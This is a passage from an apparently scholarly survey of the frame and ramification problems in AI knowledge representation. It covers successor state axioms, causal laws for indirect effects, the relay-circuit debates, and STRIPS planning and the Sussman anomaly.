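In *Probabilistic Causal Reasoning*, a 1980s paper posted online in 2013, Dean and Kanazawa claimed that combining probability with temporal projection avoids the problems nonmonotonic logics have with persistence. They gave an efficient algorithm for computing the probability of the consequences of a set of events. Their claim about persistence is fair if the causal structure counts as part of the method.

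Yager's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning via Possibility Theory* used degrees of possibility instead of probabilities on Pearl's modified version of the story. The four defaults in this version are that guns stay loaded, living people stay alive, people shot with a loaded gun die, and people shot with an unloaded gun live. Yager derived Fred's death by applying more specific defaults before general ones, and defaults about earlier times before those about later times. He justified the temporal order by "an assumed causality in the world".

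Probability has an advantage when something surprising happens. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the gun came unloaded and a 1% chance that a shot from a loaded gun fails to kill. If we then learn that Fred survived, the chance that the gun was unloaded rises to about 50%, because the two explanations are about equally likely. Morris's theory has no extension in this case. For the stolen car, if a theft is equally unlikely in each of the three periods, then once the owner finds the car gone, it is about equally likely to have been stolen in any of them. These answers require numbers for rare events like theft and misfires, so McCarthy and Hayes's old objection to probability still applies.

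## Successor state axioms, a repair without defaults

While others repaired nonmonotonic logics, a few researchers returned to ordinary logic and looked for a shorter way to write the frame axioms. In *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, Reiter (1991) gave this approach its standard form without using defaults, although he had invented default logic.

### Listing the causes of a change

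If a robot is holding a box, a traditional theory needs a frame axiom for every action that leaves the box in its grip, such as walking or painting. In 1987 Andrew Haas proposed stating which actions can end the holding instead. His axiom, with one more action that Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, added to it, is in slightly simplified notation

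Holds(Holding(x), s) ∧ ¬Holds(Holding(x), Result(a, s)) → a = PutDown(x) ∨ a = Drop(x)

If the robot stops holding an object, it has put the object down or dropped it. Walking is neither of these, so a robot holding a box still has it after a walk. Schubert called such rules explanation closure axioms, because each lists every possible explanation for one kind of change.

He also pointed out that traditional frame axioms are often false. For example, a robot that can walk and drop things at the same time may finish its walk with nothing in its hands. The robot still stops holding an object only by dropping it or putting it down, but the formula then has to allow for combined actions.

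Haas and Schubert wrote their axioms by hand. Edwin Pednault, who worked on planning, had shown in the late 1980s how to generate frame axioms mechanically from effect axioms, but his method produced separate axioms for each action-fluent pair. Reiter combined the two ideas, generating one axiom per fluent to cover all actions.

### The completeness assumption

Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, set out the derivation for students. For a fluent F, let P(a, s) be the condition under which action a makes F true in situation s, and let N(a, s) be the condition under which a makes F false. If several actions make F true, P joins them with "or". The effect axioms for F then reduce to two:

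1. P(a, s) → Holds(F, Result(a, s))
2. N(a, s) → ¬Holds(F, Result(a, s))

These imply nothing about an action that satisfies neither condition, which is the frame problem. The completeness assumption is that the listed effects are all the ways in which F can change:

3. ¬Holds(F, s) ∧ Holds(F, Result(a, s)) → P(a, s)
4. Holds(F, s) ∧ ¬Holds(F, Result(a, s)) → N(a, s)

If F becomes true, a listed cause made it true, and if F becomes false, a listed cause made it false. We also assume that no action satisfies both P and N in the same situation, since it would then make F both true and false. The four formulas together are then equivalent to one, the successor state axiom for F:

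Holds(F, Result(a, s)) ↔ P(a, s) ∨ (Holds(F, s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

A fluent holds after an action exactly when the action makes it true, or it held before and the action does not make it false.

To see why, suppose that F holds after the action. If F did not hold before, formula 3 implies P. If F held before, N must be false, because formula 2 would otherwise make F false. Either way, the right-hand side is true. Conversely, if P is true, F holds afterwards by formula 1. If F held before and N is false, F still holds by formula 4.

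Brachman and Levesque give the example of an object that breaks if somebody drops it while it is fragile or if a bomb explodes next to it, and that a repair makes whole again. Its axiom is

Holds(Broken(x), Result(a, s)) ↔ (a = Drop(x) ∧ Fragile(x)) ∨ ∃b (a = Explode(b) ∧ Holds(NextTo(b, x), s)) ∨ (Holds(Broken(x), s) ∧ a ≠ Repair(x))

The axiom implies that a phone call neither breaks nor mends a vase, because talking on the phone is not dropping, exploding or repairing anything. It covers phone calls without mentioning them because the variable a ranges over all actions. The inference also needs the premise that actions with different names are different.

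### Fred's death in ordinary logic

For the shooting story, let us add that a shot empties the gun. Loading makes Loaded true and shooting makes it false. Nothing makes Alive true, and shooting makes it false if the gun is loaded. The two successor state axioms are

Holds(Loaded, Result(a, s)) ↔ a = Load ∨ (Holds(Loaded, s) ∧ a ≠ Shoot)

Holds(Alive, Result(a, s)) ↔ Holds(Alive, s) ∧ ¬(a = Shoot ∧ Holds(Loaded, s))

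As before, S1 follows loading, S2 follows waiting and S3 follows the shot. The proof takes three lines:

1. Holds(Loaded, S1), because the action that led to S1 was Load.
2. Holds(Loaded, S2), because the gun was loaded in S1 and Wait ≠ Shoot.
3. ¬Holds(Alive, S3), because the action was Shoot and the gun was loaded in S2.

The backward step behind the anomalous model is still valid. If Fred were alive in S3, the gun could not have been loaded in S2. But the axiom for Loaded implies that it was loaded, so Fred is dead in S3 in every model of the axioms.

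The same two axioms solve the Stanford murder mystery, in which Fred is alive at first, somebody shoots at him and then waits, and Fred is dead at the end. Waiting doesn't affect Fred, so he was already dead after the shot, and by the second axiom the gun was loaded. If we don't know whether the gun was loaded or whether Fred survived, the axioms leave both questions open, unlike chronological minimization.

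In the stolen car problem, suppose that only a theft can make Parked false. If we do not know what happened in the three periods, the car's absence implies that somebody stole it in at least one of them, but the axioms give no reason to prefer the last. If the story says that only waiting took place, the missing car contradicts the axioms.

These explanations are deductions, although Shanahan had classed explanation as abduction. In *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, Schubert (1994) thought that researchers had a deep-seated prejudice against deducing causes from effects. He argued that if we may deduce that a man who falls from a skyscraper to the pavement dies, then some of Sherlock Holmes's inferences are deductions too. Both kinds of inference rely on knowledge of the world that is practically certain but not infallible.

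### How much shorter the theory becomes

In the earlier example with 10 actions and 20 fluents, Reiter's method replaces the 20 effect axioms and 180 frame axioms with 20 successor state axioms, one per fluent. These axioms are short because on average one action affects each fluent.

The theory needs the premise that the 10 actions are different from one another. Writing this out takes 45 inequalities, but a program can apply it as a general rule. The theory also needs an axiom for each action that states when the action is possible.

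In a domain with ten actions and 20 fluents, adding a fluent that no action changes takes one successor state axiom instead of ten frame axioms. Adding an eleventh action that changes 2 of the original fluents takes 18 more frame axioms. With successor state axioms, it only requires editing the axioms for those 2 fluents, because the other 18 already imply that the new action leaves their fluents unchanged.

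The saving depends on each fluent having few causes. If every action changed every fluent, the 20 axioms would have to contain 200 effects. Schubert defended the claim that the axioms are brief for "natural" theories of the kind people write, but doubted that anyone could make that claim fully precise.

A successor state axiom also allows regression, a procedure that answers a question about a later situation by replacing it with one about an earlier situation. For example, by the axiom for Alive, Fred is alive in S3 if and only if he was alive and the gun was unloaded in S2. Waiting changes neither fact, so he is alive in S3 if and only if both held in S1. But the gun was loaded in S1, the situation after loading, so Fred is not alive in S3. A program can answer such questions by working back to the initial situation.

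Short axioms do not guarantee fast reasoning. A program that works forward must still apply an axiom to each of the 20 fluents at every step, including the 18 that the action does not affect. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, therefore credited Reiter's axioms with solving only the representational part of the frame problem, and proposed a different notation for the inferential part. Schubert had already shown that logic can sometimes justify the shortcut used by STRIPS. For a stationary robot that picks up and puts down objects, he proved that looking up the most recent recorded value of "holding" gives exactly the answers his axioms imply.

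### Why only "sometimes"

The full title of Reiter's paper includes the phrase "a simple solution (sometimes)". The method requires effect axioms that specify exactly what each action does and under what conditions.

Indirect effects are one difficulty for successor state axioms. If moving a table also moves the lamp on it, the axiom for the lamp's location has to list moving the table as a cause, even if the author wrote only a constraint linking the two locations.

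Actions with uncertain outcomes are another difficulty. A coin toss makes either Heads or Tails true, but the effect axiom does not specify which, so neither fluent has a definite condition P. Craig Boutilier and Nir Friedman developed a related solution for such actions, but wrote that they had to abandon some of the main intuitions behind Reiter's.

Missing information about a condition is less of a problem. If a robot drops a cup and we do not know whether the cup is fragile, the axiom for Broken leaves open whether it breaks. Schubert had used a similar cup to argue against turning "if" into "if and only if", but his objection applies to methods that minimize change, because they imply that the cup stays whole. His closure axiom is merely weaker than Reiter's. If the cup breaks, his axiom implies that the robot dropped it. A successor state axiom with dropping as the only cause also implies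 that the cup was fragile.

Schubert's better example is a robot that can go next to either of two adjacent windows. In the effect axiom, going next to a window puts the robot next to that window. If we assume that this is the only way to get there, the robot concludes that walking to the first window cannot bring it next to the second, even though it might stop between the two. That mistake could be dangerous in Schubert's scenario, where the first window has its blinds drawn, the second does not, and a sniper is waiting across the street.

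Under his closure axiom, the robot comes to be next to an object only if it goes next to something that is not far from that object. This rules out a change when the robot paints a wall or goes to a distant table, but leaves open whether the robot ends up next to the second window. Because effects and closure are stated separately, they can leave unknown cases undecided, which a single equivalence cannot do.

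Unknown preconditions raise the qualification problem again. Brachman and Levesque write that a robot can pick up an object exactly when it is holding nothing, the object is not too heavy and the robot is next to it. That list also has to be complete, and for real actions it never is. McCarthy's example was a car that fails to start because of a potato in its tailpipe. When Schubert applied explanation closure to about a dozen test problems that Sandewall had collected, a variant of the potato problem was the only one for which he gave up on ordinary logic and suggested probabilities instead.

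The assumption also fails when other agents act out of sight. De Giacomo and Levesque, in *Progression and Regression Using Sensors*, called it strong for this reason, since people in a shared building open and close doors unpredictably. Their remedy was to put a condition in front of the axiom:

Holds(Alone, s) → [Holds(Open(d), Result(a, s)) ↔ a = OpenDoor(d) ∨ (Holds(Open(d), s) ∧ a ≠ CloseDoor(d))]

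If the robot is alone, a door's state depends only on what the robot does. If it isn't alone, it has to look at the door to know whether it is open. A security robot that closes a door and later finds it open can infer that it is not alone.

### Where the nonmonotonic step went

Suppose we learn that a new action, Unload, empties the gun. The axiom for Loaded already covers every action, and it implies that a loaded gun stays loaded through anything except a shot. Adding the sentence that the gun is not loaded after Unload would contradict it, just as the green block contradicted its frame axiom. We have to return to the list of effects, add Unload, and generate the axiom again:

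Holds(Loaded, Result(a, s)) ↔ a = Load ∨ (Holds(Loaded, s) ∧ a ≠ Shoot ∧ a ≠ Unload)

The theory no longer implies that the gun stays loaded through Unload, because we added an effect. The step from a list of effects to a theory is therefore nonmonotonic, even though each version of the theory is monotonic.

In *Explaining Explanation Closure*, Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas (1996) pressed this objection by building a logic that performs the step. Their system, PMON, uses a predicate, Occlude, for the fluents that an action may change, and a general axiom that a fluent changes only when some action occludes it. They circumscribe Occlude using only the statements about what the story's actions do, and add the observations afterwards. For the shooting story, the result is an ordinary first-order formula in which loading occludes Loaded, firing a loaded gun occludes Loaded and Alive, and nothing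 else occludes anything. Circumscription produces the closure that Schubert wrote by hand and Reiter obtained by assumption. PMON also handles some uncertain outcomes, because an action can occlude a fluent without fixing its later value.

In a 1997 debate in ETAI, Michael Gelfond treated the frame problem as part of the broader problem of representing defaults and exceptions with "elaboration tolerance", meaning that an author can extend a theory without rewriting it. He expected logics with defaults to do this better in the long run, but conceded that the mathematics of classical logic was more advanced and called the choice an open research question. Mikhail Soutchanski answered critics of Reiter's calculus by pointing to its use in Golog, a programming language that already controlled a robot.

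Schubert answered the complaint about rewriting by arguing that effect axioms also fail in a richer world. Paint and a brush are enough to paint a wall in a simple world, but in a realistic one the paint may have dried out. He wrote that researchers accept this simplification in effect axioms and object to it only in explanations. He added that Reiter's mechanical derivation should ease the worry, since nobody has to revise the closure by hand.

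Schubert also saw an advantage in stating the assumption explicitly. An author can declare the list of actions complete for one room and one hour, whereas nonmonotonic logics generally build in a much wider assumption. In one of his arguments, a storyteller adds that another action either did or did not take place between the loading and the shot. This is a tautology, so it cannot change what follows in any reasonable logic, yet it makes listeners doubt that the gun is still loaded. They had been relying on the storyteller to omit nothing relevant. Schubert concluded that this reliance belongs among the premises, where people can question it, rather than in the definition of what follows from them.

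The objection is correct about the logic, but how much it matters in practice depends on who maintains the theory. An engineer who describes a fixed machine can check each list of causes once and easily regenerate the axioms after a change. A program that has to learn new effects while it runs must regenerate the axioms itself, so a theory of its reasoning must also cover that step.

Surprising observations are harder to handle. If Fred is alive after the shot, the observation contradicts the axioms. Schubert left such cases to a separate process of belief revision. A reasoner should revise an effect axiom after finding that blue paint has dried green, but should revise the list of what happened after finding that a prankster has repainted the wall. The contradiction alone does not show which premise is false, so the reasoner has to judge, for example, whether a faulty gun or an unnoticed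 visitor is more normal.

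## Indirect effects and explicit causal laws

Successor state axioms have to list the indirect causes of a change as well as the direct ones. A lamp, for example, moves when somebody moves the table under it. Such an indirect effect is called a ramification. The ramification problem is how to derive these effects from general knowledge, so that the description of an action only has to state what the action does directly. Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith suggested the name in 1988. They took the word from J. J. Finger's thesis on how a planner can use the logical consequences of its goals to narrow its search.

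Working out the indirect effects in advance can be laborious. In *Ramification and Causality*, Thielscher (1997) considered a switch shared by n circuits, each with a second switch and a lamp. If each STRIPS-style description gives the complete outcome for one case, describing a flip of the shared switch takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ descriptions, or 2,048 for ten circuits. Successor state axioms avoid this growth because each lamp needs only one short axiom. But someone still has to trace every path from an action to a lamp, and trace them again whenever the wiring changes.

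Chains of indirect effects can be long. In one of Thielscher's examples, a lamp goes out, somebody stumbles into a chair in the dark, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and triggers the fire alarm. He suggested counting everything that happens before anyone can act again as one step.

The obvious way to supply the general knowledge is with a state constraint, a formula that must be true in every situation. If an action's direct effects violate the constraint, its indirect effects are whatever further changes make the constraint true again.

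### A suitcase with two latches

Fangzhen Lin's example from 1995 is a suitcase with a spring that opens it whenever both latches are up. If we write Up1 for "latch 1 is up", the constraint is

Up1 ∧ Up2 → Open

Latch 1 is up, latch 2 is down and the suitcase is closed. Somebody lifts latch 2. Inertia would keep latch 1 up and the suitcase closed, but the constraint does not allow both, so something else has to change. There are two ways to satisfy the constraint with as little change as possible:

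| | Latch 1 | Latch 2 | Suitcase | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended outcome | up | up | open | latch 2, suitcase |
| Anomalous outcome | down | up | closed | latch 2, latch 1 |

Neither set of changes contains the other, so both outcomes are minimal. Preferring later changes does not decide between them, because all the changes happen in the same step.

The constraint cannot settle the matter, because it has no direction. These three formulas are true in exactly the same states:

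Up1 ∧ Up2 → Open

Up2 ∧ ¬Open → ¬Up1

¬(Up1 ∧ Up2 ∧ ¬Open)

The second lets us infer that latch 1 is down when we see a closed suitcase with latch 2 up. But lifting latch 2 does not push latch 1 down, and the formulas do not distinguish between what we can infer and what the action causes.

### Minimal change and ranked fluents

In 1988, Ginsberg and Smith published an approach that keeps as many of the sentences describing the old situation as the new facts and the constraints allow. In the same year, Marianne Winslett proposed comparing complete states instead of sentences. In her definition, a possible next state satisfies the action's direct effects and the constraints, and no other state that satisfies them changes only a proper subset of the same fluents.

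This works for Andrew Baker's version of the shooting story, in which the victim is a turkey that is walking around. The constraint is Walking → Alive, and the direct effect of the shot is that the turkey is not alive. In the only minimal outcome, the turkey is dead and has stopped walking, even though the description of shooting does not mention walking.

Now suppose the turkey is already dead and somebody tries to entice it to walk. If the direct effect of enticing is Walking, the minimal outcome is a turkey that is alive and walking. The constraint should instead have yielded a precondition, called a derived qualification, that only a living turkey can be enticed. Minimal change cannot produce that precondition here.

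Minimal change also fails on a lamp that Vladimir Lifschitz described in 1990. The lamp has two switches and is lit exactly when they agree:

On ↔ (Up1 ↔ Up2)

In one puzzle, switch 1 is down, switch 2 is up and the lamp is off. If somebody flips switch 1 up, either the lamp comes on or switch 2 moves down. Lifschitz ruled out the second outcome by dividing the fluents into two kinds. Inertia applies to the positions of the switches but not to the lamp, whose state follows from theirs. Switch 2 therefore stays where it is, and the lamp comes on.

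The suitcase needs a variation on this idea, because the latches do not fully determine whether it is open. With one latch down, it could be open or closed. If inertia did not apply to Open, lifting one latch of a fully latched suitcase might open it. We can instead rank the fluents, minimizing changes to the latches (the primary fluents) before changes to the suitcase (a secondary fluent). This gives the right answer in both cases, but someone has to find a suitable rank for every fluent.

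### Causal laws and the fixed-point condition

McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, argued that a ramification has to be a change that the action causes, and that it is not enough for the action to imply it. They replaced state constraints with causal laws of the form φ ⇒ ψ, which say that the truth of φ determines the truth of ψ. Like the one-way effect rules in default logic, a causal law works as an inference rule, so ¬ψ tells us nothing about φ. But those rules led from one situation to the next, whereas causal laws connect fluents within a single state. The law for the suitcase is

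Up1 ∧ Up2 ⇒ Open

A literal is a fluent or its negation, and a state is a consistent set of literals that settles every fluent. Let S be the old state, E the direct effects of the action and C the set of causal laws. Then S′ is a possible next state if

S′ = { L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢_C L }

where L stands for a literal and ⊢_C means "yields, by ordinary logic together with the laws in C". The intersection S ∩ S′ contains the literals that inertia preserves. As with Reiter's extensions, we guess the result and then check it. The guess is correct if the preserved literals, the direct effects and the laws together yield exactly the literals in S′.

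For the suitcase, S is {Up1, ¬Up2, ¬Open} and E is {Up2}. Four states contain Up2:

| Guess S′ | Preserved by inertia | Added by E and the law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up1, Up2, Open | Up1 | Up2, Open | accepted |
| ¬Up1, Up2, ¬Open | ¬Open | Up2 | rejected, because nothing yields ¬Up1 |
| Up1, Up2, ¬Open | Up1, ¬Open | Up2, Open | rejected, because Open contradicts ¬Open |
| ¬Up1, Up2, Open | none | Up2 | rejected, because nothing yields ¬Up1 or Open |

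The only possible outcome is that the suitcase opens. If we replace the law with the original constraint, the second guess also passes, because Up2, ¬Open and the constraint imply ¬Up1. McCain and Turner proved that their condition, when used with constraints instead of laws, gives the same next states as Winslett's minimal change. They also proved that replacing constraints with the corresponding laws can remove outcomes but never add any.

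The lamp needs two laws, one that makes it lit when the switches agree and one that makes it unlit when they do not. Neither law can move a switch, so the fluents no longer need to be divided into kinds. The law for the turkey is ¬Alive ⇒ ¬Walking, so shooting a walking turkey also makes it stop walking. Enticing a dead turkey to walk has no possible next state. The turkey cannot stay dead, because the law would then yield ¬Walking, which contradicts the effect of enticing it, and it cannot come back to life, because nothing yields Alive. An action with no next state cannot be performed, so the missing precondition, that the turkey must be alive, follows from the law.

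The same condition removes a difficulty with minimizing causes. Under that approach, loading the gun could kill Fred once the theory had a separate fluent Dead. The laws ¬Alive ⇒ Dead and Dead ⇒ ¬Alive connect the two fluents. Suppose we guess that Fred is dead after the loading. Each law's conclusion is the other's premise, but neither premise can be derived from Loaded, the only literal available. The guess therefore fails, and Fred survives.

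Some constraints should only restrict what people can do. Lin and Reiter imagined a kingdom where the emperor allows at most one of two blocks to be yellow. Suppose block 2 is already yellow. If the decree is written as True ⇒ ¬(Yellow1 ∧ Yellow2), painting block 1 yellow changes the colour of block 2. If it is written as Yellow1 ∧ Yellow2 ⇒ False, there is no next state, so nobody can paint block 1 yellow. Both forms exclude the same states, so whoever writes the theory must decide whether a constraint changes the world or prevents the action.

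Directed laws can still give wrong results when combined with minimal change. In 1993, Gerhard Brewka and Joachim Hertzberg used causal rules to decide which changes count as minimal. McCain and Turner tested that proposal on an action that puts either water or wine on the table, in a house that has water but no wine. Under the causal law, if there is no wine in the house, there is none on the table. Brewka and Hertzberg's definition allows an outcome in which wine is on the table and the house has acquired some. Under the fixed-point condition, only water can appear, because nothing causes the house to have wine.

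When both latches are up, an action whose direct effect is ¬Open has no next state, because the law opens the suitcase and nothing lowers a latch. McCain and Turner accepted this result and said that to close the suitcase, one must move at least one latch at the same time. Vo and Foo objected that a person can also hold the suitcase shut against the spring. The law has no exception for holding, which is an action whose direct effect is to keep something as it is. Holding can also fail, for example if the person is not strong enough.

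### Being true and being caused

Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, stayed within the situation calculus and added a predicate, Caused(p, v, s), which means that something causes p to have the truth value v in situation s. The suitcase then has the axiom

Holds(Up1, s) ∧ Holds(Up2, s) → Caused(Open, true, s)

In Lin's theory, whatever is caused to be true is true, and a fluent keeps its value unless something causes it to be true or false. Lin kept the set of caused facts as small as the axioms allow. The theory therefore excludes the anomalous outcome, in which latch 1 drops without a cause.

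Lin's axioms still imply the original constraint, so we can use them to infer from a closed suitcase that one of the latches is down. McCain and Turner's inference rules are weaker. The rule that being dead causes not walking does not let us infer that a walking turkey is alive, although this conclusion is obvious. McCain and Turner considered this a defect, and in the second half of their paper they replaced the rules with a conditional in a modal logic. The conditional φ ⇒ ψ is true if, in every possible state, ψ holds in every part where φ holds. Since a whole state counts as a part of itself, every state satisfies the ordinary "if φ then ψ". But a part of a state may settle ¬ψ while leaving φ open, so the contrapositive ¬ψ ⇒ ¬φ does not follow. We can therefore infer that a walking turkey is alive, but the theory still does not allow an action that makes a dead turkey walk to bring it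 back to life as an indirect effect.

McCain and Turner (1997), in *Causal Theories of Action and Change*, extended the approach to simultaneous actions and things that change by themselves. In this system, inertia is itself a causal law. If f is true at time t and also at t + 1, that is sufficient cause for f to be true at t + 1. Facts about the start of the story have laws of the form f ⇒ f. White objected that nothing causes itself, and proposed reading the arrow as "explains". An explanation has to stop somewhere, so a starting fact can reasonably count as its own explanation. The objection doesn't change the system's conclusions, but it undermines the claim that the arrow always stands for causation.

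### The relay circuit and the order of effects

Ranking fluents works for the lamp and the suitcase. Thielscher designed a circuit for which two ranks are not enough. Switch 1 has two positions. When it is up and switch 2 is closed, a lamp is lit. When it is down and switch 3 is closed, a relay is active, and the active relay pulls switch 2 open:

Lamp ↔ Up1 ∧ Closed2

Relay ↔ ¬Up1 ∧ Closed3

Relay → ¬Closed2

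At the start, switch 1 is down, switch 2 is closed, switch 3 is open, and the lamp and the relay are off. If somebody closes switch 3, the relay should become active and open switch 2. But if the switches are classed as primary, and the lamp and relay as secondary, an outcome in which switch 1 jumps up, the relay stays off and the lamp comes on is equally good, because each outcome changes one further switch. Switch 2 is also hard to classify, since it controls the lamp, which suggests that it is primary, but the relay controls it, which suggests that it is secondary.

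Causal laws handle this circuit, because no law moves switch 1. Thielscher's own method was more procedural, and he had published a first version in 1995 (Thielscher, in *Computing Ramifications by Postprocessing*). The designer of a theory writes the constraints and lists which fluents can directly influence which others. For the suitcase, each latch can influence whether it is open, but not the other latch. An algorithm uses this list to turn the constraint into two causal relationships:

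Up1 causes Open if Up2

Up2 causes Open if Up1

To find the result of an action, we first make its direct changes and leave everything else alone. If the resulting state violates a constraint, we apply causal relationships one at a time until all the constraints are satisfied, keeping a record of the changes made so far. We need the record because different actions can lead to the same intermediate state. For example, suppose a spring connects two switches so that they cannot both stay closed. If one is closed and somebody closes the other, both are closed for a moment. Only the record shows which switch has just moved, and therefore which one the spring should open.

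The order in which we apply the relationships can affect the result. Thielscher showed this with a modified circuit in which switch 1 feeds the lamp and the relay at the same time, and a detector comes on when the lamp lights and then stays on:

Lamp ↔ Closed1 ∧ Closed2

Relay ↔ Closed1 ∧ Closed3

Relay → ¬Closed2

Lamp → Detector

Switches 2 and 3 are closed, switch 1 is open and everything else is off. When somebody closes switch 1, there are two possible sequences:

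| What responds first | Sequence of indirect effects | Detector at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | relay on, switch 2 opens | off |
| Lamp | lamp on, detector on, relay on, switch 2 opens, lamp off | on |

The final states differ only in the detector. The second has all the changes of the first and one more, so minimal change rules it out. McCain and Turner's condition also rules it out, because the lamp is off in the final state and so no law yields the conclusion that the detector is on. Thielscher proved that his method finds every next state that theirs does, provided that no law has a conclusion containing "or". The detector circuit shows that his method can also find next states that theirs does not.

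Vo and Foo agreed that both outcomes are possible. The description does not specify how fast the relay is or how brief a flash the detector can register, so it should allow both. They went further than Thielscher by treating the intermediate states as real states of the world that a program can reason about. Someone who finds the detector off may want to know whether the lamp never lit or lit too briefly for the detector to respond.

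### Sandewall's challenge

Wolfgang Bibel, who worked on automated deduction, discussed the circuit with three switches and a relay in a 1997 invited lecture. He concluded that Lifschitz's division of fluents fails on it and that researchers need to classify actions instead. He also credited Thielscher with the first solution to the ramification problem that overcame the deficiencies of all earlier ones.

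Erik Sandewall challenged this in ETAI in January 1998. He wrote that the failure of one way of dividing fluents does not prove that every way fails, either for this circuit or for any reasonable class of examples. He also found Bibel's formalization clumsy because its axioms had to describe how each change passes to the next component, whereas people easily understand the circuit in terms of what depends on what and what persists. Bibel referred the first point to Thielscher. He replied to the second that anyone who knew a less clumsy formalization should use it, since the logic itself was neutral.

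Sandewall was right about the first circuit, and Thielscher's own paper contains the evidence. If switch 1 is primary, switch 2 and the relay are secondary, and the lamp has a third rank, the ranking gives the intended answer. Thielscher objected that this puts similar switches in different ranks and requires the designer to analyse the whole circuit. The example therefore shows that ranking can be laborious, which is a weaker claim than Bibel's.

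The detector circuit supports the stronger claim that no ranking of the fluents will help. Under any ranking, the outcome with the detector on has an extra change, so a method that minimizes changes in every rank will reject it. But this depends on treating the flash of the lamp as part of a single step. In a logic with explicit times, the lamp could be on at one moment and off at the next, and the detector coming on would be an ordinary effect of the lamp being on. Sandewall objected more broadly to accepting a method until somebody finds a counterexample, and he wanted proofs of where each method works.

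Vo and Foo gave another counterexample, a circuit that never settles. Closing its first switch activates one relay, which opens a second switch. This releases the first relay and activates another, which closes the second switch again, and the cycle repeats until somebody opens the first switch or the battery runs out. Vo and Foo wrote that Lin's method, McCain and Turner's, and Thielscher's all fail to represent this circuit. Under McCain and Turner's condition, closing the first switch has no next state, because every candidate violates one of the laws. The theory therefore treats closing the switch as impossible, like enticing a dead turkey to walk, even though the switch can be closed.

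## The blocks world and the Sussman anomaly in planning

The Sussman anomaly is a puzzle with three toy blocks on a table, which most people can solve in three moves. It exposed a fault in how programs searched for a series of actions that would reach a goal. The Yale shooting problem, which came thirteen years later, concerned a fault in what logics inferred about a series of actions already given.

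The blocks world is a table with blocks on it. In the usual version, all the blocks are the same size, at most one block sits directly on another, and the table always has room. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it. Only one block can move at a time, and both that block and any block it moves onto must be clear. A planner is a program that takes an initial state and a goal and looks for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other.

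### How STRIPS describes actions

Planners for the blocks world took their way of describing actions from STRIPS, which was built for a robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. Cordell Green's earlier system planned by proving theorems, but it ran into the frame problem. In their technical note *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explained that Green's system needed frame axioms and might have to prove again, after every step of a possible plan, that a given box had not moved.

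Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in the published paper *STRIPS*, used theorem proving only to answer questions about a single state, such as whether an action is possible there. To find the next state, the program copies the old one and applies the action's delete and add lists. In the blocks world, moving block x from block y to the table looks like this:

- Preconditions: On(x, y), Clear(x)
- Delete: On(x, y)
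- Add: On(x, Table), Clear(y)

Suppose C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The state contains five facts: On(C, A), On(A, Table), On(B, Table), Clear(C) and Clear(B). Moving C to the table deletes the first fact and adds On(C, Table) and Clear(A). The other four remain because they are not on the action's delete list.

STRIPS also had a partial answer to the ramification problem. If two boxes are at neighbouring locations, the program may infer that they are next to each other and store that fact. Pushing one box away should remove the fact, but whoever defines the push action cannot list everything the program might have inferred. Fikes and Nilsson therefore divided facts into primitive and derived ones. The delete list names only primitive facts. The program stores each derived fact with the primitive facts it depends on, and removes it when any of them is deleted.

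To find a plan, STRIPS tries to prove the goal in the current state. If the proof fails, it looks for an action whose effects would let the proof continue, and makes that action's preconditions a new subgoal. It keeps the subgoals in a list and works on them one at a time, in order.

### The anomaly

Gerald Sussman's thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), describes HACKER, a program that improved with practice. HACKER kept a library of procedures for solving problems and wrote a new one when none of them applied. According to Chapman's *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1985), Sussman ended the thesis with a problem that HACKER could not solve properly. Allen Brown had thought of the problem, but it became known as the Sussman anomaly.

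In the initial state above, C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal, a tower with A on B and B on C, consists of two subgoals, On(A, B) and On(B, C).

Suppose a planner completes one subgoal before starting the other. If it starts with On(A, B), it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It now has to move B onto C, but A is on top of B, so it has to take A off again. If it starts with On(B, C), it puts B on C straight away. But C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a tower of three, and the planner has to take the tower apart to reach it. If the planner goes back to repair each subgoal it has undone, it eventually succeeds, but with a longer plan than necessary:

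| Approach | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A on B first | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| B on C first | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| Interleaved | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

A planner that refuses to undo a completed subgoal gets stuck in either order and finds no plan at all.

In the three-move plan, the first move clears A so that it can go onto B. The second move achieves the other subgoal, and the third puts A on B. The plan is therefore a counterexample to the assumption that a planner can always find the best plan by achieving subgoals one at a time, in some order. Chapman called a version of this assumption the strong linearity assumption, which requires all the steps that prepare for one subgoal to come before all the steps that prepare for the next.

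This assumption came from the way HACKER wrote programs, with a separate subroutine for each subgoal. HACKER could reorder the lines within a subroutine but could not move a line from one subroutine to another. Sussman gave a solution that moved a single step, but he regarded it as a hack.

The anomaly arises because the search never considers the three-move plan, even though a program can easily check that the plan works. The add and delete lists correctly give the result of every move in the table, so the anomaly, unlike the shooting problem, does not involve a wrong prediction.

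### Moving steps and leaving their order open

The first repairs allowed a planner to insert a step anywhere in a plan. David Warren's WARPLAN (1974) found an action that would achieve the new subgoal, then searched backward from the end of the plan for a place where later steps would not undo it. Suppose the plan so far is to move C to the table and A onto B. The planner cannot add the move of B onto C at the end, because A is on B, so it inserts that move one step earlier. Moving A onto B afterward leaves B on C, which completes the three-move plan.

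Richard Waldinger generalized this with regression, which lets the subgoal change as it moves back past a step. Reiter's successor state axioms later supported regression too. Waldinger's planner allowed actions with indirect or state-dependent effects, but Chapman objected that Waldinger did not explain how to compute, for actions in general, the condition that must hold beforehand.

Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH (1975) represented a plan as a partially ordered set of steps instead of a sequence. Some steps have to come before others, and the order of the rest remains open until there is a reason to fix it. Chapman and others called this nonlinear planning. Kambhampati and Nau (1996) preferred "partial-order planning" because people used "nonlinear" to mean different things.

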